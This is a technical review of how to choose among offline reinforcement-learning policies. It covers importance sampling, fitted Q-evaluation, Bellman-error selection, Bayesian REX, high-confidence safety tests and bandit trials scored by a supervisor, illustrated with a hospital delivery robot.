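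The two studies disagree about Hopper's medium-replay data. Shin and colleagues found that the average reward did slightly better than the true one, while Li and colleagues found that the true reward generally helped. The difference probably comes from the algorithm, since advantage-weighted regression stays close to imitation and may gain little from a good reward. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on the same kind of data, the true reward scored far higher than binary labels, so the reward clearly mattered to their algorithm. A control with zero reward is therefore informative only if it uses the same offline algorithm as the preference method. Neither of the first two studies tested AntMaze, which many preference papers rely on.

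The clearest evidence comes from Shin and colleagues' CartPole experiment, where one set of preferences increased clockwise spinning and another increased counter-clockwise spinning. Both policies learned from the same random runs, so the survival instinct cannot explain why they turned in opposite directions. A hospital could run a similar check on its own logs by training one policy on its staff's answers and another on the same answers reversed. If the two policies choose the same actions in nearly every logged state, the answers have made little difference.

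## Estimating which trained policy is best from recorded data alone

If a hospital trains policies on its logs using three offline algorithms with four settings each, repeats every run with five random seeds (which fix the network's starting weights) and saves ten checkpoints per run, it has 600 candidates. These can differ widely even when they come from the same run, as Fujimoto and Gu found.

Researchers rarely have to choose a policy from recorded data alone, as a hospital does. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that most papers on offline learning report results for the best settings, which the researchers found by running the policies in a simulator.

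### Why held-out data and Q-values mislead

Comparing trained models is easy in supervised learning. Someone who has trained ten image classifiers can count each one's mistakes on held-out labelled photographs, because a photograph's correct label is the same for every classifier. But a logged trip only shows what happened after the operator's action. If a candidate would have turned into the ward where the operator took the corridor, the trip doesn't show how the candidate would have fared, even if it was held out from training. The hospital could count how often each candidate agrees with the operators, but that would favour the candidate that best copies their detours.

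The hospital could also average the Q-values from each candidate's own critic at the start of each trip and deploy the candidate with the highest average. This rule tends to pick the candidate with the largest overestimate. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true return of 5, and their critics make independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 8.7 on average.

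In practice the errors also depend on the training settings. Three candidates trained with CQL might look like this:

| Strength of CQL's penalty | True return | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 7 | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 | 6.5 |
| Weak | 2 | 11 |

The rule picks the third candidate, whose weak penalty left its value estimates for unfamiliar actions too high. The first candidate ranks last because its penalty lowered its estimates.

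### Reweighting the recorded trips

Off-policy evaluation estimates each candidate's return without relying on its critic. Importance sampling, one of the oldest methods, weights each recorded trip by the probability that the candidate would have made that trip's choices, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy would have made them.

For example, suppose every trip passes two junctions. At each, the operators take the ward 20% of the time and the corridor 80% of the time, while the candidate does the reverse. The ward is a shortcut with a reward of 1, the corridor has a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. Each ward choice multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each corridor choice multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

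| Route | Share of logged trips | Weight | Return | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, ward | 4% | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| Ward, corridor | 16% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corridor, ward | 16% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corridor, corridor | 64% | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column over all logged trips is 0.04 × 32 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 1.6, which is the candidate's true return. But most of this comes from 4% of the trips. In a log of 25 trips, there is a 36% chance that no trip took the ward twice, in which case the estimate will be around 0.3. With one such trip it will be around 1.6, and with two around 2.9.

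The standard deviation of a single trip's contribution is 6.2, compared with 1.6 with only one junction. The average squared weight, which largely determines the variance, grows by a factor of 3.25 with every junction. After ten junctions it is about 131,000, so the hospital would need roughly that many logged trips to learn as much as from one trip by the candidate.

Per-decision importance sampling reduces the variance by weighting each reward only by the choices made up to that point. On a trip that takes the ward twice, the reward at the first junction then has a weight of 4 instead of 16. The standard deviation falls from 6.2 to 4.0, but the variance still grows quickly with the length of the trip.

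Importance sampling also needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which nobody recorded for the hospital's staff, so someone has to estimate them. The method fails for a policy that picks one exact steering angle in each state, such as one trained with TD3+BC, because hardly any logged angles match the policy's, so nearly every weight is zero.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids these products of weights by learning a new set of Q-values for each candidate:

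1. Fix the candidate policy π and start a new Q-network with arbitrary values.
2. For every recorded step, compute the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), using the action that the candidate would take in the next state.
3. Fit the network to these targets.
4. Compute new targets with the updated network, and repeat until the values settle.
5. Average Q(s, π(s)) over the states in which trips start.

Suppose one logged step takes the robot from a junction into a ward, with a reward of 0, and another has it hand over a parcel in that ward, with a reward of 10. The candidate policy would take both actions, γ is 0.9, and all values start at 0. The first round of FQE sets the handover's value to 10 and leaves the junction's at 0. The second round raises the junction's value to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and further rounds change nothing. The two steps can come from different trips, so FQE can evaluate a route that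 no single trip followed.

FQE's targets contain no maximum over actions, so they don't favor overestimated actions as Q-learning's do. But FQE still has to estimate the value of the actions the candidate policy would take, and actions that are rare or absent in the data can distort its estimates too. The hospital would also have to choose FQE's settings, such as the size of the network, without knowing which choice gives accurate estimates.

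Liu and colleagues tested FQE on logs from two Atari games. They trained 90 policies with CQL, varying the penalty strength and the number of training steps, and evaluated each policy on five datasets. They compared estimated and true performance using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.12 for Seaquest and 0.02 for Breakout.

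### Why choosing can be as hard as measuring

In the worst case, choosing the best candidate is no easier than estimating every candidate's return, even though the hospital only needs to know which one is best. Liu and colleagues prove this by showing how to turn any reliable selection method into an evaluation method.

A method for selecting the better of two policies can also be used to estimate a policy's return. Suppose the return is between 0 and 8. Add a new first decision to the task: either take a guaranteed reward *r* and stop, or carry on into the original task. One candidate takes the guaranteed reward, and the other carries on and follows the policy. If the method selects the policy when *r* is 4 but the guaranteed reward when *r* is 6, the policy's return must be roughly between 4 and 6. Each further test halves the range. Selection must therefore sometimes need a lot of data,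 because earlier work had already established that evaluation sometimes needs an enormous amount.

The resulting lower bound concerns methods that pick a candidate within ε of the best one with high probability. Whatever policy produced the logs, there are tasks and candidates for which any such method needs at least about

A^(H−1) / ε²

recorded trips, leaving out constants and logarithms. A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. With four directions and 11 steps, the numerator is already about a million.

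This is a claim about the worst case. If all the candidates are equally good, for instance, selection is trivial even when evaluation is hard. Conversely, any accurate evaluation method can rank candidates, and the amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of their number. FQE needs a manageable amount of data if the logs cover what every candidate would do and the network can represent the values involved. With 600 candidates, including some that learned to cut through the loading dock, the logs are unlikely to cover what all of them would do.

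### Choosing by Bellman error

Another approach is to check how well each candidate's Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation. The Bellman error is the average squared difference between Q(s, a) and the expected value of the Q-learning target. It is zero for the best policy's true Q-values. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier attempts to select policies this way did so poorly that many researchers abandoned the idea. The paper identifies conditions under which it should work and develops a more accurate way to estimate the error. It reports that this method selected good policies in a range of tasks with discrete actions, including Atari games.

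Chance outcomes make the error hard to estimate. If an action leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability, its correct Q-value is 5, but each recorded outcome differs from that by 5, giving a squared difference of 25. Liu and colleagues' method, Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES), trains a second network to predict the difference between the target and the Q-value. For the correct value of 5, the differences are −5 and +5, so the best prediction is 0 and the estimated error is 0. For a wrong value of 8, the differences are −8 and +2, so the best prediction is −3 and the estimated error is 9, the square of −3.

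The second network is trained to predict fixed targets, so the hospital can choose the network's size by testing different sizes on held-out data. There is no comparably simple way to choose FQE's settings.

In exchange, selection by Bellman error makes two demands. The logs must cover the best possible policy as well as the candidates, and at least one candidate's Q-values must come close to satisfying the Bellman equation. The shortfall of the selected policy is then at most

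2H√(C(ε_sub + ε_est))

C measures coverage, ε_sub is an upper limit on the smallest Bellman error among the candidates, and ε_est is the error in estimating it. More data reduces only ε_est. With ten steps, C = 4 and ε_sub = 0.01, the bound still allows a shortfall of 4 no matter how many trips are recorded, which is a lot if the largest possible return is 10.

Liu and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. One candidate has Q-values 100 times the correct ones, and another has the correct values plus random noise. The first chooses perfectly, because multiplying by 100 does not change the order of the values, but its Bellman error is huge. The method therefore picks the noisy candidate, and more data won't change that.

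They compared FQE and IBES on two small control problems, each with and without randomness. They scored each choice by its regret, which is the gap between the best candidate and the chosen one, divided by the gap between the best and the worst. With about 1,000 recorded episodes that covered all the candidates well, FQE had low regret. IBES did better when the data also included near-optimal behaviour, especially in CartPole, and often did better when there were few episodes. FQE typically failed because it badly overestimated one candidate. Using FQE to shortlist ten candidates and IBES to choose among them worked consistently well.

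On the Atari logs, which were not collected to ensure good coverage, none of the three methods consistently beat a random choice. Random choice had a regret of 0.40 to 0.70, depending on the game and the candidates. Among the less trained Breakout candidates, IBES tended to pick networks that had barely trained, because their Q-values and Bellman errors were both close to zero. FQE's choices varied a lot between random seeds.

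These results are less encouraging than those Zitovsky and colleagues report for Atari. Liu and colleagues tested Zitovsky's method on the small control problems, where it needed more data than IBES, but left it out of their Atari comparison. Different games, logs or candidate policies could explain the disagreement. For a hospital, FQE seems more useful for discarding weak candidates than for picking the best of the rest.

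### Predicting the ratings people would give

So far the logs have contained a reward for every step. A hospital might instead have one rating from each patient at the end of a visit. Gao, Gao and colleagues, in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023), try to estimate the average rating that a new policy would receive. They use ratings instead of comparisons because people often can't repeat an experience, such as an operation, and then rank the results.

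The simplest solution is to treat the rating as a reward for the last step and give every other step 0. Existing evaluation methods can then run unchanged, but they have very little to learn from. Gao and colleagues instead spread each rating over the steps that led to it:

1. Train a model that compresses what has happened up to each step into a short list of numbers, from which it can reconstruct the states, the ordinary rewards and the final rating.
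2. For each step, find the recorded steps with the most similar lists.
3. Train a second network to assign a reward to every step, so that the discounted rewards add up to the person's rating and similar steps get similar rewards.
4. Run any off-policy evaluation method with these rewards.

If patients gave low ratings to most visits in which the robot sped past a bed, step 3 should assign a low reward to speeding, even in visits with many harmless steps. Segment preferences pose the same credit problem, but with comparisons instead of ratings.

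They tested the method on two groups of people. The first was four Parkinson's patients with implanted devices that stimulate the brain. A policy adjusted the strength of the stimulation every two seconds, in sessions of more than ten minutes. Its ordinary reward penalised strong stimulation, which drains the battery, and a pattern of brain activity linked to the disease. The "human return" gave half the weight to the patient's satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 10, and a quarter each to measurements of hand speed and tremor.

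For each patient, the researchers estimated this score for six policies and compared the estimates with more than 100 minutes of clinical testing. The ordinary reward correlated poorly with the score, with rank correlations of −0.6, −0.2, 0.09 and 0.09, so a hospital that selected policies by the reward they were trained on could easily have picked one that patients liked less. Reconstructing the rewards made the estimates more accurate and improved the ranking with all four evaluation methods. It made little difference to which policy ranked first, partly because clinicians had already screened out risky policies and some of the rest were almost equally good.

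The second group was 1,288 university students who used a tutoring program over five years. For each of 12 problems, the program decided whether the student should work alone, get hints or see the solution. The human return here was the improvement between two exams, which is an outcome and not a judgement. Data from the first four years served to evaluate four policies used in the fifth. The table compares Gao and colleagues' reconstructed rewards with the simple approach of putting everything on the last step:

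| Evaluation method | Average error, last step | Average error, reconstructed | Rank correlation, last step | Rank correlation, reconstructed | Regret, last step | Regret, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DICE | 2.33 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| FQE | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

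The doubly robust method combines importance weights with learned Q-values. DICE estimates the ratio between how often the candidate policy would visit each state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the logs. Regret is the value lost by deploying the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best candidate.

Gao and colleagues emphasise the lower errors and better rankings, which are consistent across all four methods. Regret matters most for choosing a policy, and it improved only with DICE. The lowest regret in the experiment, 0.28, came from using the step 1 model to predict exam results directly, although its average error was 1.00. None of these differences in regret is reliable, because the experiment had only four policies to choose from, about 35 students per policy, and three random seeds. The study is still unusual in testing its estimates on real patients and students.

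### Ranking policies under many plausible rewards

When people have compared behaviour instead of rating it, researchers usually learn one reward function and evaluate every candidate policy with it. But a few dozen comparisons are compatible with many reward functions, and the candidates' ranking may depend on which one is right. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces Bayesian REX, a method that evaluates each policy under a large sample of plausible reward functions.

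The method first trains a network to describe each state with 64 numbers, or features, and then freezes the network. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so a reward function is a list of 64 weights. A random search called Markov chain Monte Carlo moves from one list to another and spends more time on lists that make people's answers more probable under the Bradley–Terry model. With 66 comparisons, the search produced 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop.

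The weighted sum also makes evaluation cheap. A policy's return under any of these rewards is

w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w₆₄Φ₆₄

where Φ is the total of each feature that the policy can expect over a trip. These totals do not depend on the weights, so the method has to find them only once per policy. It then reports the average return over all sampled rewards and the 5th percentile, a value that the return exceeds under 95% of them.

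A policy's average return across the plausible reward functions and its 5th percentile can rank policies differently. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 under every plausible reward function, while a minute of waiting is worth +0.02 under 90% of them and −0.1 under the other 10%. One policy delivers five parcels and hardly waits. Another delivers nothing and waits for 1,000 minutes, which is worth 20 under 90% of the reward functions and −100 under the rest. The idle policy has the higher average, at 8 compared with about 5, but its 5th percentile is −100, while the other policy's is about 5.

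Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in two Atari games. They compared four policies from different stages of training with one that did nothing, and in Breakout also with a policy trained on the most probable reward function:

| Game and policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, least trained | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider, most trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
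| Beam Rider, idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, least trained | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, most trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

In both games, the two measures ranked the four partly trained policies correctly. In Beam Rider, the idle policy had the highest average because the game ran for almost 100,000 steps and most of the plausible reward functions gave a small reward for each step. Its low 5th percentile made it clear that the policy was bad.

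Results were less clear in Breakout, where ranking by the 5th percentile put the idle policy above the least trained one and the policy with by far the highest true score last. The best recorded demonstration had scored only 32, so the comparisons included nothing like a game that scored 401, and the plausible rewards assigned such a game different values. A low 5th percentile therefore means that the answers so far don't rule out a bad result. It doesn't distinguish a policy that exploits the reward from one that is much better than anything in the data.

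Extra comparisons can distinguish the idle policy from the strong one. Brown and colleagues added one game by each policy, ranked the idle policy's game below all the earlier demonstrations and the strong policy's game above them, and sampled the rewards again. The strong policy's 5th percentile rose to 289, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. But this required running both policies, which an offline user may not be able to do.

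Bayesian REX also ranked games that people had played in deliberately different ways. In Beam Rider, one person pretended to play, moving and firing while trying not to hit any enemies. The method ranked this game (true score 176) below an honest but poor attempt (396) and above a game in which the player flew into enemy fire (0), which matches the order of the true scores. In the main Atari experiments, the preferences came from the game's score, so those experiments don't test how the method handles inconsistent human answers.

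A hospital would also have to estimate the feature totals for policies it has never run. It could use FQE, treating each feature as a reward. The resulting ranking would account for uncertainty about what people want but would include all of FQE's errors about what each policy would do.

### Testing a policy before returning it

A hospital that already has a working robot may only need assurance that a new policy is no worse than the old one, rather than the best candidate. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) offers such a guarantee for logs that contain rewards. The user chooses a minimum performance and a probability δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy that performs below that minimum is at most δ.

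*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) extends the guarantee to preferences. Its algorithm, POSTPI (policy optimisation and safety test for policy improvement), takes a set of comparisons, an initial policy and a value of δ. The probability that it returns a policy worse than the initial one under the true reward is at most δ, even though it runs without access to that reward.

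Safety tests of this kind usually rely on data not used in training. For example, suppose a hospital has 100 held-out estimates of how much better the new policy is than the old one, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The 95% lower confidence bound is about 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17, which is above zero, so the new policy passes. With only 25 estimates and the same average, the bound is about −0.18, and the hospital keeps the old policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies a similar test to language models. Its method learns separate reward and cost functions from human preferences and returns the trained model only if an upper confidence bound on the cost meets a safety criterion.

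Preferences also make the test harder because the held-out data contain people's choices, not returns. Estimating returns from choices requires an assumption about how the true reward influences those choices, such as the Bradley–Terry model. Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO* (2026), consider it restrictive to assume a known formula because human preferences are so complex.

In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, Tse and colleagues report that POSTPI reliably met its guarantee. With δ = 0.05, no more than 5% of runs on fresh datasets should return a policy worse than the initial one. This limit applies to all runs, including those that keep the initial policy, so fewer than 95% of the policies it approves may be improvements. If it approved a new policy in only 10% of runs, half of those approvals could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. An algorithm that always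 returned the initial policy would also meet the guarantee, so a user also needs to know how often the test finds a real improvement.

The guarantee also covers only one run of the procedure, not a search through many candidates. If a hospital ran 20 independent tests at δ = 0.05, and all 20 candidates were worse than the old policy, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 64%. Setting δ to 0.05/20 = 0.0025 per test would reduce that chance to below 5%, but far fewer good candidates would pass.

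### When the learned reward is wrong

Importance sampling, FQE and Bellman errors all estimate how much reward a policy would collect. If the reward function was learned from people's comparisons and is wrong, better estimates don't correct it. Suppose a learned reward includes deliveries and speed but not close passes. A careful policy has a return of 9 under both the learned reward and the true one, while a reckless policy has 12 under the learned reward and 2 under the true one. A perfect evaluation of the learned reward would always pick the reckless policy, though a noisy one might pick the careful policy by luck.

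The problem gets worse when the same reward function is used both to train the policies and to choose among them. Each candidate was trained to score well on that function, so the policy that best exploits the function's errors is likely to rank first. The post *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions* uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward function is accurate on its training data but leads to a bad policy.

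Sampling many rewards, as Brown and colleagues do, reveals a mistake only if some of those rewards don't share it. In Beam Rider, some penalised idling heavily enough to expose the idle policy. But if the robot's sensors don't record whether a patient was startled, no combination of features can penalise startling one. The 5th percentile may then look reassuring because every sampled reward misses the problem. A confidence bound on a learned cost has the same limitation, because it accounts for having too few test cases but not for anything the cost function leaves out.

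Mistakes can also come from the way people answer. Suppose annotators care equally about a minute saved and a close pass avoided, but close passes are harder to see on the recordings. They might choose the faster trip 95% of the time and the safer one only 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first gap in reward is 2.9 and the second is 1, so the learned reward gives a minute saved almost three times the weight of a close pass avoided. More answers of the same kind would make the estimate of this ratio more precise but would not correct it.

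The hospital can catch some of these mistakes by holding out a portion of the human answers, preferably from different annotators, and checking whether the reward function predicts them. But those answers also concern recorded trips, so if no operator ever drove past a bed at full speed, the held-out comparisons won't include it. The hospital will learn how people feel about it only when someone watches a candidate policy do it.

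## Choosing a policy through trial runs scored by a supervisor

A hospital that cannot tell from its logs which robot policy is best can test the candidates on real trips and have a supervisor score each one. It has to divide a limited number of trips among the candidates. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each trained policy is an "arm", and each trial is one episode, in this case a single trip. Trying every policy many times wastes trips on bad ones, but settling early on the current leader may mean missing a better policy that scored poorly by chance in its first few trips.

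### A score for reward and agreement

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use a bandit algorithm to choose among offline policies while an expert supervises them. They score each episode as follows and call the expected result the online score:

score = α₁ · total reward − α₂ · number of steps on which the expert disagrees

The weights α₁ and α₂ are fixed in advance. If actions are discrete, the expert disagrees whenever the policy's action differs from the expert's own. If actions are vectors of real numbers, the expert disagrees when the squared distance between the two exceeds 0.09. In HalfCheetah, an action consists of six torques between −1 and 1, so the expert agrees if each torque differs from the expert's by 0.12 (a squared distance of 0.086) but disagrees if each differs by 0.13 (a squared distance of 0.101).

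For HalfCheetah, Li and colleagues set α₁ to 1/8500 and α₂ to 1/1000, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A policy with a return of 8,500 therefore scores 1 if the expert always agrees with it and 0 if the expert never does. They trained five candidates with CQL, varying only the strength of its penalty on unfamiliar actions. The last two columns show how the candidates would score with other values of α₂:

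| CQL penalty | Return | Disagreements | Score | Score with α₂ halved | Score with α₂ five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,731 | 559 | 0.47 | 0.75 | −1.77 |
| 1 | 8,732 | 131 | 0.90 | **0.96** | 0.37 |
| 5 | 8,292 | 59 | **0.92** | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 8,076 | 49 | 0.90 | 0.93 | **0.71** |
| 100 | 7,328 | 104 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.34 |

The winner depends on how much disagreement matters. The candidate with a penalty of 5 wins only if α₂ is between about 0.7 and 2.5 times the chosen value. Below that range, the candidate with a penalty of 1 wins, and above it, the candidate with a penalty of 10 wins. Before the trials begin, a hospital would have to decide how many parcels a disagreement is worth, and the bandit algorithm can't help with that.

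The score can also favor policies whose runs end early, because it counts disagreements instead of measuring how often they occur. One Hopper candidate had 22 disagreements and a return of only 39, presumably because it fell almost at once and left the expert few actions to reject. If α₂ were six times as large, this candidate would have the highest score of the five. Dividing disagreements by the number of steps would fix this problem.

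### Choosing the next trial

The algorithm runs each candidate once. After that, it always runs the candidate with the highest value of

average score so far + β / √n

where n is the number of times that candidate has run and β is 1 in the experiments. This is an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. The second term is a bonus for candidates with few trials, whose true score might be much higher than their average.

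Suppose policy A has averaged 0.90 over 16 trips and policy B has averaged 0.70 over four. A's total is 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15 and B's is 0.70 + 0.50 = 1.20, so B drives next. If B scores 0.70 again, its total falls to just under 1.15 and A takes the following trip.

With a well-chosen β, the score lost over all trials by not always running the best candidate grows roughly as √(NK), where N is the number of candidates and K the number of trials. The average loss per trial therefore halves when K quadruples. In practice, Li and colleagues keep β constant, which can make the rule slow to retry a good policy after an unlucky run. If a good policy happens to fall on its first run and scores 0, its total is 1. A rival that steadily scores 0.90 keeps a higher total for about 100 runs, so the good policy might not be run again within the budget.

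### What the bandit found

Li and colleagues compared the bandit with a random choice and with a common rule that deploys the candidate with the highest Q-values. In HalfCheetah, the policy with the highest Q-values scored

8682/8500 − 554/1000 ≈ 0.47

and the bandit's choice scored

8308/8500 − 72/1000 ≈ 0.91

The policy chosen by the bandit had the lower return, so its advantage comes entirely from the expert's opinion. These figures average the last ten runs, so they leave out the poor performance of weak candidates tried earlier.

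They report that the bandit can identify the best model in about 100 trials, but getting close to the best score is easier than identifying the best model. If every HalfCheetah run gave exactly the candidate's average score, the rule would give the candidates about 3, 27, 33, 28 and 9 of 100 runs, in the order of the table. It would have mostly dropped the two weakest candidates but would still be switching among the other three. Those three differ by only about 0.02, so the choice among them hardly matters for deployment.

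In Walker2d, the bandit scored 0.70, matching the best candidate. Random choice scored 0.40, and the highest-Q rule scored 0.23 because the expert disagreed with the policy it chose on 688 steps per episode. The best candidate also had the highest return, so α₂ would have to more than triple before another candidate scored higher. In Hopper, the highest-Q rule found the best candidate without any trials, and it and the bandit both scored 0.77.

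The remaining test simulated a traffic light using real traffic data from Hangzhou, China. The policy chose which lanes had a green light, to keep queues short. The bandit scored 0.78, the highest-Q rule 0.75 and random choice 0.57. One candidate had both the highest return and the fewest disagreements, so it would score highest with any positive weights. The printed scores for this task fit an α₂ of 1/2000 better than the stated 1/1800, but this doesn't change the order.

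### Learning from the expert's overrides

In a second method, the expert corrects a single policy instead of helping to choose among several. When the policy's action differs too much from the expert's, the robot carries out the expert's action, and the program records that step. After each episode, the policy trains on the recorded steps.

For continuous actions, this training resembles TD3+BC, with the expert's action as the target. For discrete actions, it applies a penalty unless the Q-value of the expert's choice is at least 1 higher than that of every other action. Suppose the expert chose the corridor, and the Q-values are 8 for the corridor and 8.5 for the ward. The penalty is then 8.5 + 1 − 8 = 1.5.

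| Task | Return without fine-tuning | Return with fine-tuning | Disagreements without | Disagreements with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,362 | 7,353 | 93 | 67 |
| Hopper | 3,368 | 3,374 | 264 | 81 |
| Walker2d | 3,787 | 3,843 | 253 | 118 |
| Traffic light | 906 | 928 | 457 | 147 |

Fine-tuning barely changed the returns, but it made the policies agree with the expert much more often. Hopper's score rose from 0.70 to 0.88 and Walker2d's from 0.69 to 0.84. Both final scores were well above those of the best of the five candidates in the selection experiment. In HalfCheetah, fine-tuning reached only 0.80, so picking the best candidate worked better. For the traffic light, the paper reports an increase from 0.45 to 0.77, but calculating the scores with its stated weights gives 0.65 and 0.85.

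Li and colleagues say they fine-tuned the worst candidate for each task, but the starting scores do not match the lowest ones in their tables, which include a Hopper policy that scored about 0. The experiments therefore don't show whether overrides can fix a very bad policy. Also, as they describe the algorithm, the expert's actions earn part of the return during these episodes, so the fine-tuned policy might score lower without the expert.

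People use this kind of supervision with real robots. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes several systems in which a person watches and takes over in unsafe or difficult situations. *Training in Deployment* (2026) used human takeovers and the robot's own actions to train policies for four real-world tasks. In one task, inserting a bit, the share of time under human control fell during the session. These supervisors step in only when they see a need, which is much less work than judging every action.

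### A supervisor who judges every step

Li and colleagues used a trained policy in place of the human in their experiments, so no person scored or corrected anything. For the locomotion tasks, they trained this policy online for a million steps, and for the traffic light task they used another online algorithm.

The choice of expert also favours pessimistic candidates. The locomotion dataset is the expert's experience while learning, and the traffic data came from the expert, with a random action 20% of the time. A policy that stays close to the data therefore tends to agree with the expert. In a hospital, the supervisor may dislike the detours that the operators took, and would then disagree more often with a policy that copied the logs.

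A person could not provide this feedback at the same rate. A hundred episodes of up to 1,000 steps require up to 100,000 judgements, as many as OAP needs. In the locomotion tasks, each judgement is about a list of torques. The supervisor would have to work out what they would have done at every step while the robot is moving.

One overall score per episode would reduce the work to about 100 judgements. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) describes a robot in a public place that used this kind of feedback. After each interaction, the robot received an evaluation as a reward, and a bandit algorithm immediately used it to choose what the robot would say next. The credit problem doesn't arise here, because the bandit only has to choose between policies.

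A more serious problem is that the score counts every disagreement with the expert as an error, which penalises a policy for being better than the expert. With the HalfCheetah weights, a perfect copy of an expert with a return of 8,500 scores 1. A policy that departs from the expert on 300 steps needs a return above 11,050 to score higher, even if every departure is an improvement. The score also counts a harmless difference in steering as heavily as driving into a bed.

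Real supervisors are often wrong about individual actions. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote robot control supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, which is sensible, but their action had a higher Q\* than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. In the rest, the robot's action was at least as good, yet the online score could still count the correction against it.

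*RLIF* (2023) avoids part of this problem by using the decision to intervene as a reward signal, without assuming that the correction is good. The policy learns to avoid situations in which people step in, and it can outperform its supervisor. A bandit could similarly count interventions per trip instead of differences between actions.

Selection also takes place in live operation, so bad candidates have to act before anyone can reject them. Li and colleagues argue that this is safer than ordinary exploration because the candidates are already well trained, but their own candidates include the Hopper policy that fell almost at once and a traffic policy that the expert disagreed with on 1,641 steps per episode. The rule runs every candidate at least once, so a hospital with 600 candidates would make 600 trips before the bandit made any choice.

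### Learning about one policy from another

Trials are scarce on real robots. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), a report on a robotics competition, says that teams had only a few chances a day to test on the real robot and could not compare all their checkpoints that way. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, reduce the number of trials in three ways:

1. Start with an estimate of every candidate's return from the logs, usually from FQE.
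2. Assume that policies that act alike have similar returns, so that a trial of one is also evidence about the others.
3. Use a UCB rule to choose the next trial.

The method weights each piece of evidence by its reliability. Suppose FQE estimates a return of 6 from the logs, with an error variance of 4, and three trips average 9, with a variance of 12 for a single trip. The average of the three trips has a variance of 12/3 = 4, so the FQE estimate and the three trips get equal weight, and the combined value is 7.5.

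To measure how alike two policies are, the method looks up what each would do in 1,000 recorded states and averages the distance *d* between their actions. The assumed correlation between their returns is

exp(−d / l)

where l is a length that the method fits to the results. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that spreads evidence between related items, then updates all the candidates after every trial.

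For example, suppose policies A, B and C each have an expected return of 5 with a variance of 4, and l is 1. B is 0.2 away from A and C is 2 away, so their correlations with A are 0.82 and 0.14. A makes one trip with a return of 9, and the variance of a single trip's return is also 4. A's estimate rises halfway to the result, from 5 to 7. Without making any trips, B's estimate rises to 6.6 and C's to 5.3.

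Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated control tasks with 50 candidate policies each, and on four robot-arm tasks and three Atari games with 200 each. With budgets of around 100 trials, its average regret in all three groups was lower than that of FQE alone or of dividing the trials evenly among the candidates. Dividing them evenly did worse than FQE alone because a single episode is a noisy measure of a policy. In some tasks, returns varied more between episodes of the same policy than between policies.

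Increasing the number of robot-arm policies from 25 to 200 hardly affected the method's results, but made the results of dividing trials evenly much worse. Many of the 200 policies behaved alike, so the method did not need to try each one. The full method also gave the worst tenth of the policies at most 1.4% of the trials, compared with 10% to 12% when the researchers divided trials evenly, even with FQE estimates available. This greatly reduces the number of dangerous runs, but doesn't make any single run safe. The researchers assume that separate safety controls on the robot would stop a dangerous run.

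Good starting estimates can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but poor ones can make the results worse. On the robot-arm tasks, the method without FQE still had higher regret after 100 trials than FQE had before any trials were run. On the simulated control tasks, estimates from importance sampling or DICE were so poor that ignoring them could give better results. The researchers leave open the question of when to stop testing, which matters because FQE was already so accurate on some robot-arm tasks that further trials added almost nothing.

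DeepMind's *Active offline policy selection* (2022) also reports results on data from a real robot arm that stacked objects, with 20 candidate policies drawn from a set of 36. FQE's estimates correlated strongly with the true returns, at 0.84, but the method found a better policy than FQE alone after fewer than 200 evaluations. Finding a nearly best policy out of 20 took as long as evaluating two by the usual procedure. The researchers also used the model to pick five of 69 checkpoints of the best policy, and all five were 1.6% to 5% better than the version they had been using.

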